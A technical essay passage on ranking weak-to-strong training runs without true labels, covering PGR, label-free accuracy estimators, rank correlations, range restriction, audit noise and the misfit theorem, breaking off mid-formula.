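# Ranking weak-to-strong training runs without labels: when inaccurate accuracy estimates still give the right order

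## Choosing among weakly supervised students without labels

A capable model trained on a less capable model's imperfect labels often becomes more accurate than the model that supplied them. Researchers study this effect, called weak-to-strong generalization, mainly as a stand-in for the future problem of training AI systems that are more capable than the people training them. Those people will give feedback that is partly wrong, and they will want the system to do the task as well as it can rather than copy their mistakes.

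A developer who trains a model on a weaker model's labels usually tries several weak teachers, training methods and settings, saves copies of the model along the way, and then has to choose one to keep. Ordinarily she would score each candidate on examples with known correct answers, but here she has none. Statistical methods can estimate a model's accuracy from unlabeled examples, but the estimates are often off by many percentage points. They may still be good enough for choosing a model, provided they are too high or too low by about the same amount for every candidate.

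### The experiment and its yardstick

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, established the standard form of the experiment, which has three training runs. In the first, a small pretrained language model, the weak teacher, learns a task from true labels and then predicts the answers to examples it has not seen. These predictions, some of them wrong, are the weak labels. In the second, a larger pretrained model, the strong student, learns the task from the weak labels alone. In the third, another copy of the larger model learns from true labels, and its accuracy serves as the ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could do with perfect supervision. Burns and colleagues ran the experiment on 22 language-classification datasets, all recast as yes-or-no questions, on chess puzzles, and on the data used to train ChatGPT's reward model,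 which predicts which of two replies a person will prefer.

Their yardstick is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − teacher accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − teacher accuracy)

A student that matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. In a side experiment on image recognition, the teacher was 56.6% accurate, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, so the student recovered 7.6 of 18.3 points, a PGR of about 0.42. A smaller student in the same experiment reached only 60.7%, but its ceiling was 63.7%, so its PGR was higher, at about 0.58.

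PGR and accuracy can rank two students in opposite orders if their teachers or base models differ. In that case, a developer who wants the most accurate student should look at accuracy. When the candidates share a teacher and a ceiling, the two orders are the same, because PGR is then just accuracy on a different scale.

PGR also magnifies small differences in accuracy. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a teacher with 1.8 billion parameters and a student with 14 billion, both from the open Qwen family, and the ceiling is 9.6 to 11 points above the teacher. One point of student accuracy is therefore worth nine or ten points of PGR, so picking a student a point or two below the best is a real loss.

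### What can differ between two students

From here on, a configuration is one complete way of producing a student: the teacher, training method, hyperparameters (settings the developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate), stopping point and random seed.

Choosing the most accurate teacher available is not a safe rule. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) constructs two cases in which the teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The student's error depends on whether it can represent, and therefore learn, the teachers' large errors. Burns and colleagues saw something similar in practice. They built several sets of weak labels with identical error rates but different kinds of mistakes, such as random mistakes or mistakes on the longest questions, and the students trained on them generalized very differently.

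It is also hard to choose one training method for every setting. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confident predictions even where they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this "confidence loss" raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training. The interpretability team at EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, tried a version of the same loss with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. It beat plain training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on a paired t-test).

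A more extensive search for methods does not obviously help. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes a 2026 experiment in which Anthropic had nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better weak-to-strong methods. The instances could test ideas on an evaluation server, and success was measured by PGR, which can't be computed without true labels. They reached a PGR of 0.97, against 0.23 for two human researchers. The best method then scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on reviewing code, and it brought no significant gain when Anthropic applied it to a production model. The method that performs best on labelled tasks may well not be the right choice when there are no labels.

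The stopping point matters because students tend to learn the task first and the teacher's mistakes later. When the gap between teacher and student was large, Burns and colleagues often saw the student's true accuracy rise and then fall well before it finished one pass through the training data. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reports the same rise and fall in a small network trained on 20,000 weakly labeled examples. With only 75 examples, that network fitted the weak labels perfectly and stayed close to its teacher's accuracy.

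### How Burns and colleagues tuned their own runs

The footnotes and appendices contain mixed evidence on whether the original experiment avoided the selection problem by using true labels to make these choices.

The stopping points in the main results were chosen without ground-truth labels. On the language tasks, students trained for up to two epochs (passes over the data), with early stopping based on their accuracy against weak labels on a separate validation set. Students trained for five epochs on chess and one on reward modeling, without early stopping.

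In a footnote, the authors concede that they checked students against true labels many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they kept their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language datasets out of that process. They report in the appendix that they tuned hyperparameters only on smaller models and on 8 datasets. They don't say which labels they used to score the tuning, but given the footnote, they probably used true labels. They also give the maximum weight of the confidence loss (0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others) without saying how they chose those values.

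This seems a reasonable protocol for a scientific test, and the authors say openly that they used true labels for evaluation. But the settings behind the main results probably come from cases where labels were available, and a developer without labels might not have found them.

Burns and colleagues also measured how much PGR suffers when the stopping point is chosen without true labels. They "cheated" by stopping each student where its true test accuracy peaked. On the language tasks, this raised PGR by 15 percentage points over the end of training and by 10 points over stopping on weak labels, so weak labels captured only about a third of the available gain. Burns and colleagues caution that the peak of a noisy curve slightly overstates the best accuracy. In reward modeling, the gain from cheating was around 5 points. The gain also depends on the training method. For large gaps between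 teacher and student, stopping on true labels beat stopping on weak labels by 15 points under plain training but by only about 5 under the confidence loss.

EleutherAI also used weak labels to decide when to stop training its students. It concluded that even when a model happens to generalize as intended, someone has to verify this with a signal more reliable than naive human supervision.

### Scores that use no true labels

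A label-free estimator is a score meant to track a student's accuracy, computed without true labels for the test items. Its inputs can be the student's predictions, the weak labels, the models' internal activations or the predictions of other models. Burns and colleagues listed reliable label-free estimation as an open question. They also suggested properties of a good student that might be measurable without true labels: the student should disagree with the teacher where the teacher is wrong, the task should come naturally to the pretrained model, and the student's answers should be consistent.

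Most of the estimators that people have since proposed or borrowed belong to one of four families, which stay fairly close to those hints.

- Disagreement scores measure how far a student's predictions depart from the weak teacher's labels, a quantity known as misfit.
- Representation-overlap scores, such as the one in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), compare the internal activations of teacher and student to predict how much of the teacher's error the student will take over.
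- Confidence scores, the subject of *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025), look at how sure a model's predictions are and how they spread over the possible answers.
- Agreement and consistency scores measure how often separate models give the same answer, or how often one model repeats its answer when the question changes only in wording.

A label-free estimator scores students without labels, but its hyperparameters may have been chosen using them. In one experiment, *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tuned these for each dataset over a grid of 98 combinations and reported the best result, which can only be identified by knowing the students' true accuracies. In another experiment that varied the settings, the correlation with true performance stayed positive in most cases. This is reassuring about the direction of the correlation, but less so about its size.

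Researchers check an estimator with held-back labels, which are true labels used only after training and selection are finished. What they compute from these labels depends on what the estimator is for.

### The right level and the right order

Estimating a student's accuracy is a different problem from estimating which of two students is more accurate. The distinction came up early in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns how to act from recorded data, and trying out a candidate policy (a rule for choosing actions) in the real world can be expensive or dangerous. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) trained 256 policies for each task, estimated each policy's value from the recorded data, and then ran every policy in simulation to measure its actual value. The estimates from training were almost all too high.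 Overestimating every policy by the same amount would not have changed the ranking, but the overestimates were largest for one learning algorithm, D4PG. On the simulated humanoid tasks, D4PG appeared to produce the best policies but actually produced the worst.

Work on selection in that field therefore pays little attention to the size of the error. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which deals with healthcare, leaves out mean squared error because the scores need only correlate with true performance. *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (2026) similarly puts ranking accuracy ahead of precise scoring for language models. However, *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that someone about to deploy a policy may still need an absolute measure of its quality to judge the cost and danger. Likewise, a perfect ranking of students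 identifies the best candidate, but that student may still be too inaccurate to use.

Most of what follows uses five measures. One is mean absolute error, the average distance between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points. It only makes sense for estimators that output an accuracy, and many scores are not accuracies.

Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau both compare orders and ignore the sizes of the scores. For rho, one replaces the true accuracies and the estimates by their ranks and takes the ordinary linear correlation between the two sets of ranks. If there are n students, no ties, and d is the difference between a student's two ranks, this comes to

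rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Tau is based on all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of students. A pair is concordant if the estimator ranks the truly better student higher and discordant if it ranks that student lower. Without ties, tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Both measures range from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order.

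Neither gives extra weight to the top of the list, which matters most to someone choosing a single student. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, modifies tau so that mistakes near the top count for more. The student in first place gets weight 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, and each pair counts with the sum of its two weights. A student's weight can differ between the true and estimated orders, so Vigna computes the index with the weights from each order and averages the two results. Vigna also ranked the pages of English Wikipedia by two standard measures of importance, PageRank and the number of incoming links. The top 20 pages were nearly the same, but tau was only 0.75 because of noise among millions of obscure pages. The weighted version was 0.95.

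Selection regret is the true accuracy of the best student minus that of the student the estimator picks. *Model-Centric Diagnostics* (2026) calls this a selection gap. It used a gradient-based score to choose among saved checkpoints and reports an average gap of 4.24% over seven architectures, or 1.12% after tuning the score for each architecture. Paine and colleagues use a more forgiving version, regret@k, for a developer who can properly test the k highest-scoring candidates and keep the best.

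### Five students and two estimators

A constructed example shows how much these measures can differ. Five students have true accuracies between 71% and 74%, and two estimators predict these accuracies.

| Student | True accuracy | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0 | 86.0 | 72.4 |
| 2 | 72.0 | 87.2 | 71.6 |
| 3 | 72.5 | 87.4 | 73.1 |
| 4 | 73.0 | 88.5 | 72.2 |
| 5 | 74.0 | 89.0 | 73.2 |

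Estimator A estimates accuracy poorly, with a mean absolute error of about 15 points. A developer who trusted it would think that a student that gets one question in four wrong gets only one in nine wrong. But its estimates put the students in the same order as their true accuracies, so rho and tau are both 1.

Estimator B has a mean absolute error of only 0.8 points. It ranks the five students, listed here from worst to best, as 3, 1, 4, 2 and 5. The squared rank differences are 4, 1, 1, 4 and 0, which sum to 10, so rho is 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. B orders seven of the ten pairs correctly and three incorrectly (students 1 and 2, 1 and 4, 3 and 4), so tau is 0.4. Vigna's weighted tau is higher, about 0.58, because none of the three mistakes involves the top student.

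Both estimators rank student 5 first, so both have a selection regret of zero. B has a much lower mean error, while A has a higher rank correlation. Mean error matters when deciding whether a student is good enough to deploy. Rank correlation matters when making a shortlist or finding out which methods tend to work better. Regret matters when only one student will be kept.

B's small error is also weak evidence that it can rank the students, because a developer who wrote down 72.5 for every student would have the same mean absolute error of 0.8 and no ordering at all. When the true accuracies are this close together, an estimator can have a small error and still give little information about which student is better. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) found rankings less reliable in this situation. *CoEval* (2026) reports a rho of 0.95 for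 a label-free ranking of thirteen language models, but they range from GPT-4o down to a model with one billion parameters. Five students trained from the same base model are likely to be much harder to tell apart.

Zero regret on a single set of candidates is also weak evidence, since picking one of the five students at random achieves it one time in five. B picked the best student by a margin of only a tenth of a point. If its estimate for student 3 were 73.3 instead of 73.1, its mean error would rise only from 0.80 to 0.84, but it would pick student 3 and lose 1.5 points of accuracy, as much as a random pick loses on average.

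## When errors cancel, and why narrow accuracy spreads scramble the order

In the five-student example, an estimator that was about 15 points too high for everyone still put all five students in the right order. To see when this happens, it helps to split the estimate for a configuration c into four parts:

estimate(c) = true accuracy(c) + shared bias + configuration-specific bias(c) + sampling noise(c)

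Shared bias is the error that makes the estimator too high or too low by the same amount for every configuration. Configuration-specific bias is the remaining systematic error, which varies between configurations. For example, a confidence score will probably overrate a student whose training objective rewarded confident predictions. Sampling noise arises because the score comes from a limited number of unlabeled items, and a different set would have given a slightly different score.

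### Which errors change the order

Subtracting the estimate for student j from the estimate for student i gives

estimated gap = true accuracy gap + difference in configuration-specific bias + difference in sampling noise

The shared bias cancels out. The estimator puts the pair in the wrong order when the sum of the last two terms has the opposite sign from the true gap and a larger magnitude. Suppose student i is 2 points more accurate than student j. If the estimator is 5 points too low for both, the order is right. If it is 1 point too low for i and 1.5 points too high for j, the errors differ by 2.5 points and i appears half a point less accurate than j.

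The order also stays the same under any increasing transformation of the scores, provided it is the same one for every student. Even if an estimator's output can't be read as an accuracy, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau are still 1 if it always rises with accuracy. In practice, scores also contain errors, which can change the order more easily when the score rises slowly with accuracy. If a confidence score rises only from 0.970 to 0.973 as accuracy goes from 71% to 74%, an error of 0.005 is enough to swap the best and worst students.

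Of the two remaining kinds of error, configuration-specific bias is usually the more serious, because adding unlabeled items doesn't reduce it. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of items, and unlabeled items are usually easy to collect.

Bias is especially harmful when it is related to accuracy. In the offline reinforcement learning experiments of Paine and colleagues, the algorithm that performed worst on the humanoid tasks received the largest overestimates. If an estimator's bias falls by more than one point for every point of accuracy gained, the estimator ranks the students in reverse order, and more data won't help.

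### The same estimator on a narrower range

The accuracy spread is the standard deviation of true accuracy across the configurations being compared. Suppose for simplicity that the estimator's remaining errors are unrelated to accuracy. The linear correlation between estimate and accuracy is then

correlation = accuracy spread / √(accuracy spread² + error SD²)

where the error SD is the standard deviation of the configuration-specific bias and sampling noise together.

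If an estimator correlates at 0.95 with accuracy over a set of models whose accuracy spread is 10 points, its error SD is about 3.3 points by the formula. If the same estimator, with the same errors, has to rank students with a spread of 1 point, the correlation falls to 1/√(1 + 10.8), or about 0.29. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

The values in the table below are calculated, not measured. The calculation keeps the error SD at 3.3 points and assumes that accuracies and errors are normally distributed. The last two columns give the average selection regret when a developer picks one of ten students using the estimator or at random.

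| Accuracy spread (points) | Correlation | Pairs in the right order | Regret, using the estimator | Regret, picking at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.8 | 15.4 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 81% | 1.3 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 74% | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 67% | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 59% | 1.1 | 1.5 |

At a spread of 1 point, the estimator orders 59% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. Regret hardly changes across the table, because students that are hard to tell apart are also close in accuracy. But the estimator's advantage in regret over a random pick falls from 14.6 points at a spread of 10 points to less than half a point at a spread of 1 point. A regret of about one point can still matter when the ceiling is close to the teacher.

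The assumption that errors stay the same size is debatable. Students trained from one base model on one set of weak labels resemble each other more than randomly chosen models do, so the estimator may well have similar errors on all of them. That would turn some of the configuration-specific bias into shared bias and raise the correlation. But I know of no general reason to expect the errors to shrink as fast as the spread, and a high correlation over a wide range of models doesn't show whether they do.

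### Evidence from ranking datasets

*Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* offers some empirical evidence on the size of performance differences. It ranks datasets from different domains by how well a given classifier is expected to do on each, rather than ranking students.

The study used tweets from 15 American cities, labeled offensive or not (GeoOLID), and Amazon reviews from 15 product categories, labeled positive, neutral or negative. The researchers trained or prompted a base classifier with examples from one domain, then used a second model, the error predictor, to predict which of the classifier's answers in other domains were wrong. They estimated accuracy in each domain as the share of answers not flagged as errors, and compared the resulting order of domains with the true one.

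Accuracy averaged 81% on GeoOLID, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points across domains, and 70% on Amazon, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest average rho of any error predictor was 0.635 on GeoOLID but only 0.392 on Amazon. The authors attribute the difference to the Amazon accuracies being closer together.

The range formula allows a rough check if we treat rho as a linear correlation. With Llama 3.1 8B as the error predictor, rho was 0.625 on GeoOLID, which implies an error SD of about 3.5 points. Errors of the same size on Amazon would give a correlation of 0.39, and the reported value is 0.392. This agreement is probably partly luck, because the other predictors don't fit. Gemma 3 12B had a rho of 0.635 on GeoOLID, so the formula predicts about 0.40 on Amazon, but the reported value is −0.015. For a simple linear model, rho rose from 0.126 on GeoOLID to 0.346 on Amazon,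 even though the spread is narrower on Amazon.

The spread explains some of the difference between the two datasets, but the kind of errors each predictor makes seems to matter at least as much. These two factors are hard to separate with only two datasets, which also differ in task and text.

The authors also varied the spread artificially, starting from fully correct predictions in one domain and adding more and more errors in the others. As the differences in accuracy grew, rho rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. In one version they added errors at random, and in the other only to items that the error predictor had already flagged. The rankings were more stable in the second version, which favors the predictor by construction but illustrates the authors' other conclusion, that ranking depends on whether predicted errors coincide with actual ones.

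### The audit has noise of its own

The accuracies that researchers measure with held-back labels are uncertain too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. For answers marked right or wrong, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of items)

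At 80% accuracy on 1,000 items, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000), or 1.26 points.

That is larger than an accuracy spread of 1 point. Even if an estimator gave every student's true accuracy exactly, and the audit noise were independent from student to student, the correlation between the estimates and the measured accuracies would be only 1/√(1 + 1.6), or about 0.62, where 1.6 is the square of 1.26. This is the audit's noise ceiling. An estimator that correlates at 0.8 with true accuracy would, on average, show a correlation of about 0.5 with measured accuracy. This arithmetic means that a disappointing audit result may reflect a small test set rather than a bad estimator.

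The ceiling applies when the developer cares about accuracy on new items of the same kind, as she normally does. If the audit uses the same items for the estimates and the measured accuracies, the correlation can exceed the ceiling, because a score based on a student's answers may partly reflect luck in that sample. The correlation then overstates how well the estimator would rank the students on new items.

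### Students scored on the same items

The figure of 0.62 is too pessimistic for most audits, because they test all students on the same items. If the sample contains many hard items, every student's measured accuracy drops, and a drop they all share doesn't affect their order.

How much of the noise cancels depends on how strongly the students' item scores are correlated, that is, how far they get the same items right and wrong. Call this correlation k. For students of similar accuracy, a share k of the noise variance is common to all of them and drops out, and only the remaining 1 − k can change the order. The ceiling becomes

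ceiling = accuracy spread / √(accuracy spread² + (1 − k) × standard error²)

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular tests. With an accuracy spread of 1 point and 1,000 items at 80% accuracy, these correlations give ceilings between 0.69 and 0.82.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reaches the middle of this range by a different method. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most tests, the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as the standard error of one model's accuracy. If the two models' noise were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times as large. For two equally accurate models, this rule of thumb implies a k of 0.5 and a ceiling of about 0.75.

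Wang can reduce the noise much further for models that write out their answers, by sampling several answers to each question and averaging. This doesn't help with the classifiers in most weak-to-strong experiments, because they give the same prediction every time for a given question.

Students fine-tuned from one base model probably agree more than frontier models from different companies. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes twelve fine-tuning runs of one system, with three random seeds for each of four training set sizes. All twelve runs were right on the same 92.0% of test items and wrong on the same 1.8%, so only the other 6.2% depended on the run. From the average overlap between the runs' errors, I calculate a k of a little over 0.7. Only items on which two students differ can show which is better, so it makes sense to use scarce labels on those items.

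This cancellation both helps and hurts estimators. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) compared automatic metrics with human ratings and found that a metric usually correlates less with the difference between two systems' ratings than with either system's rating. This may be because metrics are good at detecting hard items, which helps in estimating one student's accuracy but contributes little to comparing two students on the same items.

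The surest way to reduce audit noise is to use a larger test set. To raise the ceiling to 0.95 at a spread of 1 point and 80% accuracy, an audit would need about 14,800 items if the noise were independent, or about 7,400 with a k of 0.5. Miller does a similar calculation for a single pair of models and finds that, under his assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference four times out of five takes 969 questions. He suggests at least 1,000 for new tests. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so a 1-point difference would take about 8,700.

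These numbers hold only if the items are independent. Miller found standard errors up to three times as large on a reading test where many questions concern the same passage. Weak-to-strong test sets can have the same problem. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, for instance, turns each multiple-choice question into yes-or-no items, one for each candidate answer. A student that doesn't know the topic may get all of them wrong together, in which case 1,000 items carry less information than 1,000 separate questions.

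### Pooling tasks and model sizes

Pooling all tasks to compute one rank correlation can make a useless estimator look good. A researcher may be tempted to do this when each task has only a handful of students.

The two datasets in the cross-domain study can serve as an example, although the study computed correlations separately for each dataset. Suppose 15 domains have accuracies around 70% and 15 have accuracies around 81%, with no overlap between the groups. Suppose also that an estimator ranks every domain in the higher group above every domain in the lower group, but orders the domains within each group at random. Over all 30 domains, rho would average about 0.75 and tau about 0.52, even though both average zero within each group.

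The pooled rho becomes more misleading as the number of groups grows. For k groups of equal size that don't overlap, it is about 1 − 1/k², so three tasks give 0.89 and ten tasks give 0.99. Yet this estimator would not help a developer choose among students for one task.

Pooling across model sizes has the same effect. Larger models tend to be more accurate, so almost any score related to size will rank a mixed collection quite well. CoEval's high rho could be partly due to this, since its models differ greatly in size. Ranking the same models by parameter count alone would show how much the estimator adds.

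Pooling tasks can also make a good estimator look bad. Suppose the students on one task have accuracies from 70% to 74%, those on another have accuracies from 80% to 84%, and the estimator is exactly 20 points too high on the first task and correct on the second. It orders the students perfectly within each task, but the pooled rho is about −0.5 because the bias, which is the same for every student on the first task, ranks them all above the students on the second.

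The obvious solution is to compute the correlation within each task, with the base model held fixed, and then average over tasks. The correlation on a single task is too noisy to rely on. With seven students, an estimator whose scores are unrelated to true accuracy has a rho with a standard deviation of 1/√6, or about 0.41, so a value of 0.5 on one task could easily occur by chance.

### How far apart are weak-to-strong methods?

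It therefore matters how large accuracy spreads are in practice. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* has a useful table for judging this, which compares seven training methods on three question-answering tasks: SciQ (science), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) and CosmosQA (commonsense reading comprehension). The student is always Qwen-14B, and the teacher is either Qwen-1.8B or the much weaker GPT-2.

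The methods are plain fine-tuning on the weak labels, five other loss functions, and the paper's own selective method, in which the student uses its own answer instead of the weak label when a classifier predicts that the student knows the answer. The numbers are test accuracies in percent. I added the bottom row.

| Method | SciQ, GPT-2 | SciQ, Qwen | BoolQ, GPT-2 | BoolQ, Qwen | CosmosQA, GPT-2 | CosmosQA, Qwen |
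|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher itself | 64.7 | 83.8 | 64.9 | 78.9 | 67.2 | 79.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 77.9 | 88.1 | 65.9 | 80.9 | 72.0 | 81.4 |
| Confidence loss | 82.2 | 89.5 | 62.2 | 82.5 | 73.4 | 81.3 |
| Product loss | 81.6 | 89.4 | 61.0 | 82.5 | 73.4 | 83.0 |
| Adaptive loss | 74.0 | 89.6 | 62.8 | 81.8 | 67.8 | 80.1 |
| Reverse KL loss | 78.5 | 88.6 | 66.3 | 82.6 | 74.1 | 82.5 |
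| Jensen–Shannon loss | 80.0 | 88.8 | 65.8 | 83.3 | 72.0 | 81.8 |
| Selective method | 83.3 | 90.6 | 68.6 | 83.4 | 75.1 | 83.9 |
| Standard deviation across the seven methods | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The spread in accuracy is 2.4 to 3.2 points with GPT-2 as the teacher, but 0.8 to 1.2 points with Qwen-1.8B, a better teacher that is closer to the ceiling. The hypothetical estimator with an error SD of 3.3 points would correlate with accuracy at about 0.6 to 0.7 with GPT-2 as the teacher and about 0.25 to 0.35 with Qwen-1.8B. With GPT-2, it might at least help to avoid failures such as the three loss functions that left the student less accurate than its teacher on BoolQ.

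The true spreads are probably smaller than those in the table. The paper gives no error bars and doesn't mention repeated runs, so the differences between methods include both test-set noise and random variation in training. If the SciQ test set has 1,000 items and k is 0.5, test-set noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.7 points at 89% accuracy. The true spread would then be only about 0.4 points, compared with the observed 0.8. The selective method comes first in all six columns, which is some evidence that its lead is real, but on BoolQ with the Qwen teacher it leads by just 0.06 points.

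The order of the methods also depends on the teacher. On SciQ, the adaptive loss ranks last with GPT-2 as the teacher and second with Qwen-1.8B. Comparing the two teachers' orders, I get a rho of 0.46 on both SciQ and BoolQ, and 0.82 on CosmosQA. Even if a developer used true labels to rank the methods with one teacher, that ranking would be an imperfect guide to the order with the other.

EleutherAI found a similar pattern in its replications, which trained Llama 3 8B on labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B. The team left out four datasets on which all models were nearly perfect. On the other 21, the student consistently beat its teacher, but the team struggled to find a method that consistently beat plain training.

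The team tried two more rounds of training in which the student relabeled the data for a fresh copy of itself, but performance didn't consistently improve. Neither a loss that penalizes uncertain predictions nor one that trains only on items where the student is unsure was convincingly better. The team also used simple classifiers on the student's internal activations to replace or filter the weak labels. These did poorly on many datasets and occasionally beat the student on others. Only the confidence loss showed what the team calls "possible signs" of consistent gains.

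Those signs are hard to interpret. By my calculation, a test that only counts the loss function's 16 wins on 21 datasets would give a one-sided p-value of about 0.013. But the t-test, which uses the size of the differences, showed no significant gain, and neither did a Wilcoxon test, which uses their ranks (p = 0.079). This is probably because the loss function mostly won by small margins and sometimes lost by larger ones. It was also the best of three modified loss functions, so its win count probably includes some luck.

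EleutherAI measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a student scores a randomly chosen positive item higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Differences in AUC can't be converted directly into an accuracy spread. EleutherAI doesn't mention repeated runs with different seeds in its post. The choice of loss may also matter more for larger students, as it did for Burns and colleagues.

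Spreads can be much wider than this. In Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers, the best result was so far above the human baseline that even a crude estimator might tell the two apart. But a developer who has discarded the obviously bad options is more likely to face a spread of around one point.

### Differences between seeds and between checkpoints

Two students can differ in accuracy even if only their random seeds differ. A lucky seed is a real advantage if a developer is choosing which of ten trained students to keep, but it is noise if she is choosing a method for the next, larger run. Suppose the methods' average accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point, and seeds add variation with a standard deviation of 1 point. Then the true accuracy of one run per method correlates with the method averages at only 0.71. Averaging three runs per method would raise the correlation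 to 0.87.

I have not found a weak-to-strong study that separates the effects of seeds and methods in this way, but results from ordinary fine-tuning suggest that seeds can matter a lot. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with different seeds, which changed the initialization and the order of the data. On a 1,000-item benchmark, the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error. The paper concludes that "[we] had been reporting differences finer than our ruler could resolve."

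*Phantom Gains* (2026) compared two ways to train a model on its own answers. Over three seeds, STaR improved accuracy by 5.6, 5.6 and 6.9 points, while a method based on majority votes among the model's answers changed it by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. STaR did better on every seed, but someone who ran only the first seed would have thought that both methods work.

The HALDETECT runs also showed a misleading trend. With the seed used for the submitted system, the error rate fell from 4.9% to 3.5% as the training set grew, which looked like a clear benefit from more data. But with three new seeds, the average error rate stayed at about 4% for every training set size.

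The problem is not always this bad. Wang compared pairs of runs that differed only in their training seed and counted how many differences were statistically significant. One question-answering test had more significant differences than chance would produce, and HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, had fewer.

Checkpoints from a single run can be much easier to tell apart. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked math solutions with three seeds. Average accuracy on MATH500, a set of math problems, was 79.3% after 10 steps, 68.2% after 20, 88.1% after 40 and 90.6% after 80. The standard deviation between seeds was at most half a point at the first three checkpoints and one point at the last. An estimator with an error SD of 3.3 points would almost always rank the step-20 checkpoint below the step-40 one. It would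 get the order of the last two checkpoints, which are 2.5 points apart, wrong about three times in ten.

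## Ranking by disagreement between student and teacher

Disagreement with the teacher is the easiest label-free score to compute, because a developer can always compare a student's answers with the weak labels. It is less clear whether she should prefer students that disagree more or students that disagree less. If she stops training when accuracy on the weak labels peaks, she is treating disagreement as a bad sign. But a student can only outperform its teacher by disagreeing with it, and in an influential theory of weak-to-strong generalization, disagreement measures how much the student has improved.

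### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved the main result for tasks in which a model predicts a number. They define error as the average squared difference between the predictions and the truth, and misfit as the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's. Their theorem is

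student error ≤ teacher error − misfit

If the teacher's error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's error is at most 3.

The theorem has three conditions. The student must match the weak labels as closely as any function it could have learned. The set of functions it can learn must contain the true function. The set must also be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set also belongs to it. A developer can easily satisfy convexity by freezing the pretrained model and training only a linear final layer.

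The proof treats each function as a point, with the average squared difference between two functions as their squared distance. The student S is the point in a convex set nearest to the teacher W, and the truth T is also in the set. Because the set is convex, it contains the whole line segment from S to T. A small step from S towards T can't bring the student closer to W, because S is already the nearest point, so the angle at S between W and T must be at least 90 degrees. As in Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from W to T is therefore at least the squared distance from W to S plus the squared distance from S to T. This means the teacher's error is at least the misfit plus the student's error.

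With a linear final layer, the student could also move from S directly away from T, so the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the inequality becomes an equality. The teacher's error minus the misfit would then equal the student's error, so ranking students by this difference would give the correct order. In simulations with linear final layers, Charikar and colleagues found that the student's gain over its teacher was very close to the misfit.

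Real students only approximately meet the conditions. A second theorem covers a student that can't represent the truth exactly and is trained on a finite number of weak labels, by adding error terms to the bound. One term grows with the square root of the smallest error the student could achieve. The others shrink with the fourth root of the number of weak labels, so halving them takes sixteen times as many labels. These terms can differ between students, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the order stays the same.

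A large misfit can also mean that the student is worse than its teacher. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models in their simulations, so that the one with the better internal representation became the teacher, the student did worse than its teacher by about the misfit. The same happened without a swap when they pretrained both models on very little data, because the larger student network then learned a worse representation than the smaller teacher. A developer therefore needs other evidence that the student has the better representation before interpreting a large misfit as a gain.

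### Extending the theorem to classification

Most weak-to-strong experiments use classification, where squared error is not the usual loss. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to Bregman divergences, a family of losses built from convex functions. For a convex function ψ of one variable, the divergence between x and y is

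D(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ψ′(y) × (x − y)

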